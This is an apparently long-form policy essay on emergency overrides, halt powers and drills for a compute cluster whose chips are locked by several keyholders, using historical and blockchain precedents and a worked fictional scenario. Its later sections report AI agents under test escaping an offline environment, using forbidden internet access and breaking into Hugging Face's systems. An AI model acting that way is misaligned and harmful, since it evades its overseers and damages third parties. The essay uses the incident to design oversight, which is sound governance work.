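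Kreilinger also feared that Hungary, having lost one veto, would use its others more. Hungary did later delay that loan, but it had blocked plenty before, so it is unclear how much of the delay was retaliation. The same danger arises on a cluster when three of five keyholders use an override despite the other two's objection. If changing the rules takes four signatures, those two can together block the next change.

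Article 122 is better evidence for including an emergency override than for leaving one out. The governments wanted to get past the veto so badly that they used a clause few lawyers had thought would apply, but they did it openly, under a text that courts can examine. Rules enforced by chips can't be reinterpreted in this way. If the agreement has no override, governments under that much pressure would have to look for a way around the hardware, and they would have good reason to keep it secret.

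## Writing an emergency override with limits

An override must be quick enough that no party feels it needs a secret bypass, and narrow enough that an attacker gains little by faking an emergency. The drafter must decide who declares the emergency, who acts, what they may do and for how long, what they must record, and what happens if they misuse the power. Other institutions have faced each of these choices, and their solutions have known flaws.

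### Keeping the declaration away from the power

Anyone who gains power from an emergency has a reason to declare one. The Roman Republic had the Senate judge whether there was an emergency but gave the emergency powers to someone else. In a grave crisis, the Senate advised the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. A consul then named someone, normally not a consul, who received sweeping powers for a particular task and had to give them up within six months. Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, treat this dictatorship as the model for constitutions that separate the two roles.

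Scholars disagree about how much the formal rules achieved. van den Berge, in *Aims and Methods of Legal History*, argues that informal restraints, more than legal ones, kept dictators in check, and *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* calls the Roman precedent "widely cited but ill understood". The time limit also eventually failed. According to Schmitt (1926), in *Dictatorship*, Rome had no dictators between 202 and 82 BC, when a special law made the general Sulla dictator indefinitely. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both men had armies behind them and got the rule changed instead of breaking it. The emergency clause for a cluster should therefore be as hard to change as the list of keyholders.

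Splitting the roles does little if the powers have no limits. Schmitt explains that from 133 BC, the Roman Senate dealt with unrest by telling the consuls to protect the state, and the consuls took this as permission to ignore the law when they acted against citizens labelled as enemies. The Senate declared the emergency and the consuls responded to it, but nobody had said what the consuls could do or when they had to stop.

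For a cluster, the body that declares an emergency could be a panel of national computer emergency teams, the agencies that already help organizations under cyberattack. These teams hold no keys, so declaring an emergency would give them no control over the chips. A government could still pressure its own team, so the panel should include teams from several countries and require more than one to agree to a declaration.

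### Triggers fixed in advance

A numerical trigger in the agreement reduces the need for judgement. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1974), which founded the International Energy Agency after the Arab oil embargo, requires members to cut consumption and share oil if the group's supply falls, or seems about to fall, by at least 7% of normal consumption. The agency's staff make the finding. Members then have four 48-hour periods, eight days in all, to review it, and the measures go ahead unless a special majority votes to stop or change them. Members have another fifteen days to carry them out.

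A government that dislikes sharing its oil therefore cannot block the scheme by refusing to vote, which is an advantage in an emergency clause. But members never activated the sharing scheme in the agreement's first fifty years. The Iranian revolution of 1979 removed about 4 or 5% of world supply, and oil prices more than doubled as buyers rushed to build up stocks. The trigger was based only on lost supply, although much of the damage came through higher prices. In later crises, including the 1991 Gulf War and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members instead jointly released oil from their reserves, which did not depend on the 7% finding.

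A cluster's trigger might be that 200 hospitals in at least two member countries have lost their records systems. The holiday-weekend worm could meet that test, but an attack on the power grid would not, however severe. An attacker who wants the override available could also infect enough hospitals to reach the threshold. The threshold works better as a minimum that the panel must confirm has been met before it declares an emergency that allows computing to start. For an override that only stops computing, either the threshold or the panel's judgement could be enough.

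### Fewer votes, with some vetoes left

The European Stability Mechanism, which lends to euro-area governments in financial trouble, lowers its voting threshold in an emergency, but its largest members keep their vetoes. Under its 2012 treaty, any member's finance minister can normally block a loan by voting against it. If the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that a failure to act urgently would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability, 85% of the votes cast is enough to approve the loan. Each country's votes are proportional to its share of the capital. Germany has about 27%, France 20% and Italy 18%, so each can still block a loan alone, while Finland, with less than 2%, cannot.

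In July 2015, when Finland's government was reluctant to lend to Greece a third time, this clause meant that the loan could have gone ahead without Finland's agreement. Finland agreed in the end, and the ministers did not need the emergency vote. The clause may have helped by making a refusal pointless, though there is no way to know. Here too, the institutions that declare the emergency have no vote on the loan, but they are not entirely disinterested because they help to negotiate and monitor its conditions.

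A cluster that normally needs all five signatures could switch to weighted votes in an emergency, with 30 votes for each of the two regulators, 15 each for the operating company and the auditor, 10 for the international body, and a threshold of 75. If the auditor and the international body are out of reach, the other three hold exactly 75 votes and can start the work. Either regulator can still block it alone. On a cluster that normally needs only four of the five signatures, the same weights would be worse, because they would give each regulator a veto in an emergency that it does not have on an ordinary day. A refusal also gives the most leverage during a crisis, when hospitals are failing and every hour matters, so the vetoes that remain are the most open to hold-up.

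### What the actors may do

Blockchain networks often leave this part of the clause almost blank. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on top of Ethereum, is governed by votes of its token holders, but any nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can change its software immediately. In April 2026, after thieves took about $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, the council froze 30,766 ether of the proceeds, worth about $70 million. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced a core contract, used the new version to send a transaction as if the thief had sent it, and restored the original contract, all in one step. Only a vote of the token holders could release the money.

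Most people who replied to the notice welcomed the freeze, but several objected to the council having the power to impose it. One pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address in the same way, and that nothing limited this ability to recovering stolen funds. Another complained that the council had no published criteria for acting and had not said whether outside authorities had been involved. A different reply defended the freeze as a model of narrowly scoped emergency power. The critics have the better argument, because the council chose the narrow scope itself and could have chosen a wider one. Their worry about precedent also proved reasonable, because the council acted again on 30 October 2026, freezing 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens after a theft from the Binance exchange, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen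 Binance Hack Assets*.

The same incident also shows the harm a slow procedure can cause. One of the critics noted that Aave, a lending service exposed to the Kelp DAO theft, could not change its risk settings in time because every change had to go through its normal voting process. Arbitrum's council can act very quickly. It finished an emergency repair about two hours after receiving notice, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), although another repair, in May 2026, took about 66 hours.

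Keyholders can get some of that speed without granting open-ended power if they agree on a closed list of workloads before a crisis and choose only from that list during one.

### How long, and who can renew

An emergency can outlast its end date if the people who declared it can also extend it. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948. Its parliament can renew the declaration once a year, and Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that renewal, which should prompt a reassessment, has become routine. A government with a majority in parliament also controls the renewal.

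Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed gradually raising the majority needed to extend an emergency. After a terrorist attack, the US president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress met. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months, 60% for the next two, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every later extension. In the 435-member House of Representatives, these majorities are 218, 261, 305 and 348 votes, so 88 members would eventually be enough to end the emergency. As the attack recedes, the government needs more of the opposition to agree that the danger is still real.

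High voting thresholds are easiest to meet just after an attack. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the House approved the use of military force by 420 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0. That authorization had no expiry date and was still in force more than twenty years later. Under Ackerman's scheme it would probably have survived the early votes easily, but its later supporters would have had to keep winning new majorities to extend it. A government could also let an emergency lapse and declare a new one, which would reset the threshold to its lowest level.

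In a small group, several of Ackerman's steps require the same number of votes. With five keyholders, a simple majority and 60% both mean three votes, while 70% and 80% both mean four. A cluster of that size can therefore use a single step, from three signatures to four. Requiring a fourth signature also stops the original three keyholders from renewing the override on their own. If the cluster's ordinary rule is 4-of-5, raising the threshold to five would achieve little, because four keyholders could approve the work as an ordinary job.

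### What to record, and what follows misuse

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency, provided that they immediately tell the other parties which ones and why. Many governments that restricted rights during the Covid-19 pandemic never sent a notice, and the treaty did not make the restrictions depend on one. Chips could enforce this kind of condition by rejecting any emergency licence without proof that it was already in a log open to all five keyholders, much as Buterin suggested for weekly signatures. Nobody could then use the override in secret, which was the main danger with Ronin's forgotten permission.

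Punishing misuse is harder, because signers who fear a lawsuit may refuse to act in a real emergency. Binance has offered to cover the legal costs and liabilities of Arbitrum's council members, with no upper limit and no end date, except for fraud or wilful misconduct. This protects people who had to decide quickly. But the company that gets its assets back would be paying to defend the people who froze them, and signers who expect such an offer have a reason to favour whoever can afford to make it.

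When members of the European Stability Mechanism use its emergency vote to approve a loan, the Mechanism must move some of its own funds, not the borrower's, into a special reserve to cover losses on that loan. Keyholders could likewise pay into a common fund, which would be used to compensate customers whose work an emergency displaces and to pay to defend signers who acted honestly. The fund would not deter a state that expects to gain more from one misuse than it could lose, so the agreement must also limit in advance how much damage a misuse can do.

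### A clause for an AI cluster

For the cluster with five keyholders and an ordinary 4-of-5 rule, the clause might read:

1. An emergency begins when three of five named computer emergency teams, none of which holds an ordinary key, sign a statement describing the attack.
2. Any three keyholders may then license a workload from the closed list.
3. Each entry on the list needs four keyholders' signatures, names the exact software and model, states who receives the results, and expires after six months.
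4. An emergency licence covers at most 5% of the chips and lasts 72 hours. Extending it for the same incident takes four signatures.
5. The chips accept a licence only with proof that it appears in the shared log.
6. Each keyholder may sign two emergency licences a year. An outside reviewer reports on every use within 30 days, and a keyholder who signed in bad faith loses its emergency signature for two years.

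The list could include a program that searches the hospitals' software for the flaw the worm uses, a sealed copy of a hospital network for testing patches, and an existing model that analyses captured malware. It should not include any training, or any tool whose instructions the user can rewrite freely. Even the flaw-finding program is useful to an attacker, so its results should go only to the company that maintains the software and to all five keyholders.

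Most of the override's protection against misuse comes from the closed list. If only one misuse in 100 could pass as something on the list, the override would raise the share of misuse that gets through from 0.046% to 0.054%, the same increase as with a check that catches 99% of false emergencies. Unlike a check on declarations, the list also works when an attacker causes a real emergency. The one in 100 is a guess, and the true figure depends on how carefully the keyholders write each entry.

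A cap on compute still leaves room for a large training run. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the clause allows 5,000 chips for 72 hours, or 360,000 chip-hours, about 0.4% of a six-week run on the whole cluster. But if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, that is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations at full speed, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run of that size. To stay below 10^22 operations, where the treaty would start monitoring training, an emergency could use only about 39 chips for 72 hours, probably too few to defend a hospital network. The cap therefore limits how much a misuse can do and how much ordinary work it displaces, but only the list can keep training out.

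If each of the five keyholders can sign only two emergency licences a year, they can issue at most three, since each licence takes three signatures. This stops them from extending an emergency indefinitely by letting it lapse and declaring a new one. The limit could leave the cluster without an override in a year with several emergencies, but four keyholders can still approve urgent work in the ordinary way.

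Requiring a separate panel makes the override less reliable. If each keyholder and each emergency team has an independent 90% chance of answering within two hours, three of five keyholders are available 99% of the time, and both groups have enough people 98% of the time. On a holiday weekend, when that chance might be only 70%, the figures fall to 84% and 70%. Even then, the override is more likely to be available than the ordinary rule, which needs four keyholders and could be met only 53% of the time. An attack that took down many of their networks at once would lower all these figures, so the teams should keep duty officers and use different networks.

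### An override that only stops computing

The clause above allows work to start in an emergency. A different emergency power would let one keyholder stop a job or the whole cluster for a short time. This power is much safer against misuse, because a rogue keyholder or a thief with a stolen key could only leave chips idle and delay work, not run anything forbidden. The listed defensive workloads should be exempt, because a state attacking the hospitals would otherwise have a reason to switch off the cluster that defends them.

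The power to stop is still a source of hold-up, because idle chips cost money whatever the reason. In *Killswitch Protocols*, Alston, Killian and David contrast two groups of workers who can stop work. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who saw a problem could stop the whole line. This improved production, but probably only because the company and its workers trusted each other. Unions stop work to win concessions, and strikes put pressure on employers by costing them money. Keyholders chosen because their interests differ will sometimes behave more like a union, stopping the chips to win concessions. Alston and colleagues also warn that sharing control of a stop widely gives people with hostile aims more ways to reach it.

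For the company that loses $2 million a day, a 72-hour stop costs $6 million. If the keyholder loses nothing, an equal bargain would let it charge $3 million for not using the power. If it can extend the stop to thirty days, the price returns to $30 million. A short limit therefore matters more for an override that stops work than for one that starts it. If each keyholder may order two 72-hour stops a year, five keyholders can idle the cluster for at most 30 days a year. That is a large cost for a precaution, but the company knows the maximum in advance.

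The keyholder who ordered a stop should also have no power to lift it, because it could demand concessions in return. The stop could run for its fixed time unless the other four keyholders agree to end it sooner. The keyholder could then no longer bargain over ending a stop, but it could still threaten to order one. Because the operator could block a stop order, the chips would have to pause whenever a regular signal from any keyholder fails to arrive, so a broken cable would also stop them.

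Arbitrum's freezes are a kind of stop, and undoing them has been much slower than making them. Token holders backed the release of the April funds in a preliminary vote, with 90.96% in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court Imposed Restraining Order* reports that the remaining votes and waiting periods were due to take about 35 days. By then, people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, whose hackers were suspected of the theft, had obtained an order restraining the transfer. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Granted Liability Reprieve in North Korea Asset Forfeiture Case* reports that a federal judge later allowed the transfer. The vote on returning the Binance assets was due to close on 4 December 2026, but a court in Abu Dhabi had issued an injunction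 covering those assets.

The token holders had good reason to be careful with stolen money, whereas an idle cluster raises no question of ownership. But a stop with no end date still gives outsiders time to make claims. If the chips stay locked until the parties vote to release them, a ministry with an unrelated grievance can make its demand in the meantime. A stop that expires automatically leaves much less time for this.

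### Crises that no such clause serves

The closed list covers urgent work the keyholders foresaw, and the ordinary rule covers new work that can wait for review. Neither helps when defenders need a large, unforeseen workload within hours. Suppose the worm spreads through a type of medical device that no tool on the list can read, and the defenders want to train a model overnight on captured copies of its code. All five computer emergency teams may agree that the crisis is real, and three keyholders may be eager to sign, but the chips will not run the job because it is not on the list. With two keyholders out of reach, the defenders can't get approval under the ordinary rule either.

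A new disease could create the same problem. Keyholders might have approved a program that predicts how known drugs bind to a virus, but researchers might need one that designs new proteins. That program could also help somebody design a toxin, so the biosecurity agency would want days to examine it. A leak from a rival laboratory might persuade some governments that they must start a training run at once to keep up. The clause is meant to exclude that training run, however urgent it seems.

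Arbitrum's council can respond to unforeseen problems within hours because nine members acting together can install any code. Giving three keyholders the same freedom would bring back the unchecked 3-of-5 override and the misuse it allows. A drafter can narrow the gap that a limited override leaves in emergency response by letting small jobs run without signatures, keeping reviewers on call at weekends and adding new tools to the approved list soon after each incident. The agreement should state the remaining gap, so that a government that cannot accept it objects before joining rather than looking for a way around the locks during an attack.

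## Testing an arrangement: a worked example

A drafter can find many of an arrangement's weaknesses on paper by listing who can use or block each power, then following the rules hour by hour through a few hypothetical weeks in which things go wrong. The arrangement tested here is fictional and combines rules from the earlier sections.

### The rules

Five keyholders share a cluster of 100,000 chips. A is the government of the country where the cluster stands, B and C are two other governments, D is an independent auditor, and E is an international body. The company that operates the cluster holds no key and has to obey A's laws.

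1. A training run of more than 10^24 operations needs four signatures. The whole cluster could perform that many in under three hours. Smaller jobs need no signature of their own.
2. Any two keyholders can halt a large run for 72 hours. The run then continues for at least 96 hours before anyone can halt it again.
3. All ordinary work depends on a standing licence that expires every Monday at noon. Three signatures extend it for a week.
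4. If the licence lapses, models that four keyholders have approved keep serving users.
5. In an emergency, three signatures start any program on a list of defensive tools that four keyholders approved in advance. This works even if the standing licence has lapsed, and it ends after 72 hours.
6. Changes to the rules, the lists, the keyholders or their shares of the cluster need four signatures.

The emergency rule omits the separate panel and yearly limits proposed in the previous section, so the test can show what goes wrong without them.

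The operator could block a stop order, so under rule 2 each keyholder instead sends an hourly signal while it has no objection to the run. If fewer than four signals arrive, the chips pause the run.

| Power | Fewest who can use it | Fewest who can block it | With two keyholders out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large run | 4 | 2 | Nobody can use it |
| Halt a large run | 2 | 4 | The run halts by itself |
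| Renew the licence | 3 | 3 | Any one of the other three can block it |
| Use the emergency route | 3 | 3 | Any one of the other three can block it |
| Change the rules | 4 | 2 | Nobody can use it |

With everyone present, no single keyholder can do or block anything. Any four can do everything, including replacing the fifth.

For the last row, *Governable AI* (2025) points out that signatures on new rules also reveal any changes made to them on the way to the hardware. The operator could still decline to install the new rules, so each weekly licence should state which version of the rules it works with. Three keyholders could then renew a licence for an older version, but a shared log would show that they had done so.

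### The host government wants a forbidden use

Suppose the agreement bans mass surveillance, and A wants a model that searches intercepted messages for political opponents.

- **Hour 0.** A requests a large run, which it describes as a translation model for its courts. A and B sign.
- **Hour 26.** D finds phone intercepts in the training data and signs a refusal. E refuses four hours later, so the run cannot start.
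- **Hour 40.** A orders the operator to start it anyway. The chips ignore the command.
- **Hour 48.** A feeds the intercepts to a translation model that the keyholders approved long ago, and its staff search the output.

The rules stop the training run but not the surveillance, because an approved model needs no further signature, whatever its users do with it. B, C, D and E could withdraw the approval if all four agreed, but every court and hospital that relied on the model would lose it too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that the parties must decide "very deliberately" who can grant such permanent approvals.

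A could also seize the building. If its police cut the cables just after a Monday renewal, the chips would pause any large run for 72 hours, then continue it for about four days until the licence lapsed. The whole cluster could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 operations in those four days. A could not start a different run, but it would hold a more advanced version of a model that the others had paid for and could no longer reach. After the licence lapsed, the approved models would keep running indefinitely for A alone. Approvals that expire after six months would limit this, but hospitals would then depend on four keyholders agreeing twice a year.

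### B demands a larger share

B has a fifth of the cluster's time and wants a third. On Monday the operator requests a six-week run, and B refuses to sign until the others increase its share.

Within an hour A, C, D and E have signed, and the run starts. At hour 20, B promises C some of the extra time, and both stop sending their signals. The chips pause the run for three days, resume it for four, and pause it again.

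The run now takes 75 days instead of 42, including 33 idle days. At the earlier examples' rate of $2 million a day, the idle days cost the operator $66 million unless smaller jobs can fill them. The four-signature rule prevented B from extracting concessions alone, but the halt rule allows B to do so with one ally.

Allowing each keyholder to join only one halt per run would reduce the loss to three days and $6 million. Two keyholders with a sincere worry would face the same limit and have 72 hours to convince others.

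### C and D are unreachable

At six on a Friday evening, a damaged cable cuts off C and D, who use the same telecoms company. An hour later, the chips detect that the signals are missing and pause every large run, although nobody has objected to any of the runs.

The licence expires at hour 66, Monday noon. A, B and E must all sign to renew it, so each has a veto. B again asks for a larger share. A and E cannot grant it, because changing the shares takes four signatures, but they could promise to vote for it later. If they refuse and B does not sign, the licence lapses and everything stops except the approved models serving hospitals. If B signs, the runs resume at hour 73.

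The floor under approved models works well here. A worse problem arises if C and D have lost their keys for good. The three who remain can renew the licence every week, but they can never start another large run or replace the missing keyholders, because both need four signatures. The agreement therefore needs a deputy for each keyholder from the start, with a separate key and a different network. If deputies could sign at any time, attackers would have a second key to steal for each keyholder, so the chips could accept a deputy's signature only after the main key has gone unused for several days.

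### A real attack needs an unplanned tool

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a worm begins shutting down infusion pumps, and C's network also goes down. A, B and E sign an emergency licence at hour 2, and a listed program starts searching the pumps' software for the flaw. By hour 9 it has found nothing, because it cannot read the pumps' unusual code.

The defenders want to train a model on that code, using 20,000 chips for 24 hours, or about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. This needs four signatures, but they have only three because D wants two days to inspect the data. At hour 11 the defenders start a run half that size, which needs no signature because it stays below the limit. The resulting model may not be good enough. The chips should count the operations that went into the starting model toward the limit, or anyone could build a large model through a series of small runs.

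The rules deliver the planned tool within two hours but not the full unplanned run. In this case, the size limit in rule 1 helps the defenders more than the emergency route does. The limit also lets anyone on the cluster train an attack tool of the same size without review.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had a similar problem when AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the attack logs, more than 17,000 recorded events, to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company advises defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident".

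The keyholders could put such a model on the emergency list, but the analysis needed a tool whose instructions users can rewrite freely, and the previous section advised against listing those. It would be better to run the model as a small job under the standing licence, since reading logs takes little compute. The defenders should also keep a copy somewhere that doesn't depend on the cluster.

### Three keyholders declare a false emergency

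A, B and C want to find weaknesses in a rival country's power grid. At hour 0 they falsely declare that an attack is under way and license the listed flaw-finding program. D and E object within the hour but cannot stop the program, because blocking an emergency licence takes three keyholders and the power to halt covers only large training runs.

At hour 6 the program returns a list of flaws in the grid's control software. The licence ends at hour 72, and at hour 73 the same three sign another. Nothing in the rules prevents this, so they could keep the program running all year with about 120 licences. The yearly limit from the previous section would allow only three licences.

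The list does prevent worse things, since A, B and C cannot train a weapon model, add a program to the list or change the rules. But much of the harm occurred in the first six hours, and no limit on duration would have helped. An entry on the list should therefore also specify which systems the program may examine. If the results went to all five keyholders, as the previous section proposed, D and E could warn the power company.

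### Changing one rule

B had leverage during the network failure because renewing the licence required signatures from all three remaining keyholders. Suppose the parties lower the requirement to two. At hour 66, A and E renew the licence without meeting B's demand, and the paused runs resume that evening.

The new rule does worse in the case of the forbidden use. Suppose that four keyholders approve A's translation run in good faith, and C, D and E discover its real purpose on a Wednesday. Under the original rule, they halt the run at once and refuse to renew the licence on Monday. A and B cannot supply three signatures, so the run ends. Under the new rule, A and B can renew the licence by themselves every week. C, D and E can still halt the run for three days in every seven, but this only delays its completion. Ending it would take all four keyholders other than A.

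The change doesn't address a false emergency or an unplanned defensive job. It also wouldn't fully restart the cluster while C and D are away, since large runs would still pause for three days a week.

Requiring three signatures is the better rule for this cluster. Deputies and separate networks can deal with most absences, but nothing else in the agreement can stop a host that needs only one other party's support to keep its licence.

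### How long it takes to notice

The hours in these cases assume that somebody notices a problem quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face gives a more realistic clock. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing the hacking skills of its models in an environment meant to have no internet access. OpenAI published a technical report with times to the minute, from which these intervals follow:

| Interval | Length |
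|---|---|
| Staff see agents using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access (26 May) until the alert that led to the shutdown (19 July) | 54 days |
| A monitoring tool flags activity that staff trace to the test (27 June) until the agents' first command on Hugging Face's servers (11 July) | 14 days |
| First command until administrator access in several of Hugging Face's clusters | under 13 hours |
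| First command until the alert on 19 July | 188 hours |
| That alert until staff begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First command until OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in (20 July) | about 9 days |

Hugging Face itself ended the attack by cutting the agents' network access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about 46 hours after the first command in OpenAI's timeline. Hugging Face's own security tools had raised alarms, but nobody had connected them in time. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

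The best evidence on gathering signatures in a crisis comes from Arbitrum's council, which needed nine signatures to freeze the stolen Kelp DAO money. BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* dates the theft to 18 April 2026. Arbitrum dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported it almost a day earlier, so it must have happened on the evening of the 20th. The council therefore took between two and three days. Much of the delay was probably deliberation, since a member quoted in MetaTrader's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) described "countless hours of debates". The council can sign much faster, as it did when it completed an earlier repair in two hours.

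Noticing the problem therefore took much longer than collecting signatures probably would. OpenAI could stop its tests without anyone else's approval, yet they ran for eight days after the first command on Hugging Face's servers. On 27 June, its on-call staff had looked at the warning and advised that stopping was not required. If two keyholders had decided to act on that warning, the tests would have stopped eleven days before the break-in, even after three days of debate. But outside keyholders would probably have seen less than OpenAI's staff did, so the power to halt is of little use unless the people who hold it receive the alerts.

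The comparison reverses once an attack is under way. The agents went from one server to administrator access in under 13 hours, so a council that debates for two days would act far too late. An emergency route that required signers to name the attacker would have become available about nine days late.

A short stop may also achieve little. On 5 July, after the agents had taken over an internal software server, OpenAI took the server offline. It closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July the agents were back on the internet. A 72-hour halt that expires automatically could end the same way, with the cause still unknown. Requiring a written diagnosis before a run resumes would help, but whoever has to accept the diagnosis could demand something in return.

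Rule 2 would not have applied to these tests, because it covers only large training runs and the tests were evaluations of existing models. The keyholders should be able to halt any job except approved services and listed defensive work.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but outsiders cannot easily check this. The same default suits a cluster, because five institutions will seldom gather two signatures in half an hour on a Saturday night. The operator's duty officer should therefore pause a suspicious job alone, and the keyholders can then decide whether to extend the pause.

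### What to measure

Once the cluster is running, five figures would show most of the problems in these cases.

The log should record the time to authorize, measured from a complete request to the last required signature, and a separate time for each keyholder. An average hides weekend delays, so the log should also show the slowest tenth of requests.

Refusal rates from the first year are weak evidence about individual keyholders. Suppose there are 40 harmless requests for large runs a year and each keyholder wrongly refuses 10% of them, the rate assumed in the earlier error table. Each would refuse four a year on average, but chance alone would produce anything from one to eight refusals in 97% of years. A keyholder who refuses seven may be obstructive, careful or unlucky, and it would take several years of refusals to tell which.

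Requests dropped before filing are the hardest to count and may matter most. If B's refusals fall from eight to two while requests fall from 40 to 25, B may have become more reasonable, or applicants may have learned what B wants and either agreed to it beforehand or given up. The operator could log every serious enquiry, and D could interview would-be applicants who never filed, though some will not talk because they expect to need B's signature again.

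Override frequency can mislead whether it is high or low. Frequent overrides may mean the ordinary rule is too strict, as at the Norwegian hospital. If there are no overrides for years, there may have been no emergencies, or nobody may know how to use the override.

The number of drills and what failed in each belong on the same page. In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), a paper about who can stop a frontier AI system, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest two more measures. One is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of stops. The other is the time between a warning sign and an adequate assessment of it, which was about two months in OpenAI's case.

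### Drills and their limits

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every organization that claims a power to stop for a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that it has used or tested under independent observation. If it has done neither, it should say so. They call an untested stop "a claim, not a fact". They cite Switzerland's financial regulator as an example of an unused power. It worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023.

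The test takes little effort to apply, and an arrangement can't easily pass it with a policy document. The paper acknowledges that its evidence for the test is mostly analogy, and three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. Still, a drafter doesn't need much evidence to prefer a stop mechanism that has already worked once.

On the example cluster, every part of the arrangement could have its own drill:

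- Two keyholders halt a real training run for an hour, with an outside observer at the site. If the whole cluster is idle, this costs about $83,000.
- The operator lets the licence lapse on 1% of the chips, and the observer checks that approved models continue and other work stops.
- Two keyholders, chosen by lot on a weekend, may not answer, and the other three have to renew the licence.
- Three keyholders start a listed defensive program without warning, and the log records how long each signature took.
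- D puts a harmless warning sign in the system and tells nobody, to see how long the operator takes to report it.

The last drill tests whether people notice a warning, which the other drills skip because they begin with a telephone call. OpenAI's staff noticed the warning of 27 June but misjudged it. Even the last drill cannot test that kind of judgement very well, because people in a drill soon learn that the right answer is to stop.

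A few successful drills are also weak evidence that an arrangement will work. After twelve drills without a failure, the chance of failure could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. Drills normally rely on telephones and networks that a real attack could disable.

Drills do not show what a keyholder will do when it has something to gain. B will sign promptly in every drill, because it cannot win a larger share by holding out. A will not rehearse sending police into its own data centre, and a government with a secret way around the locks has no reason to use it in a drill.
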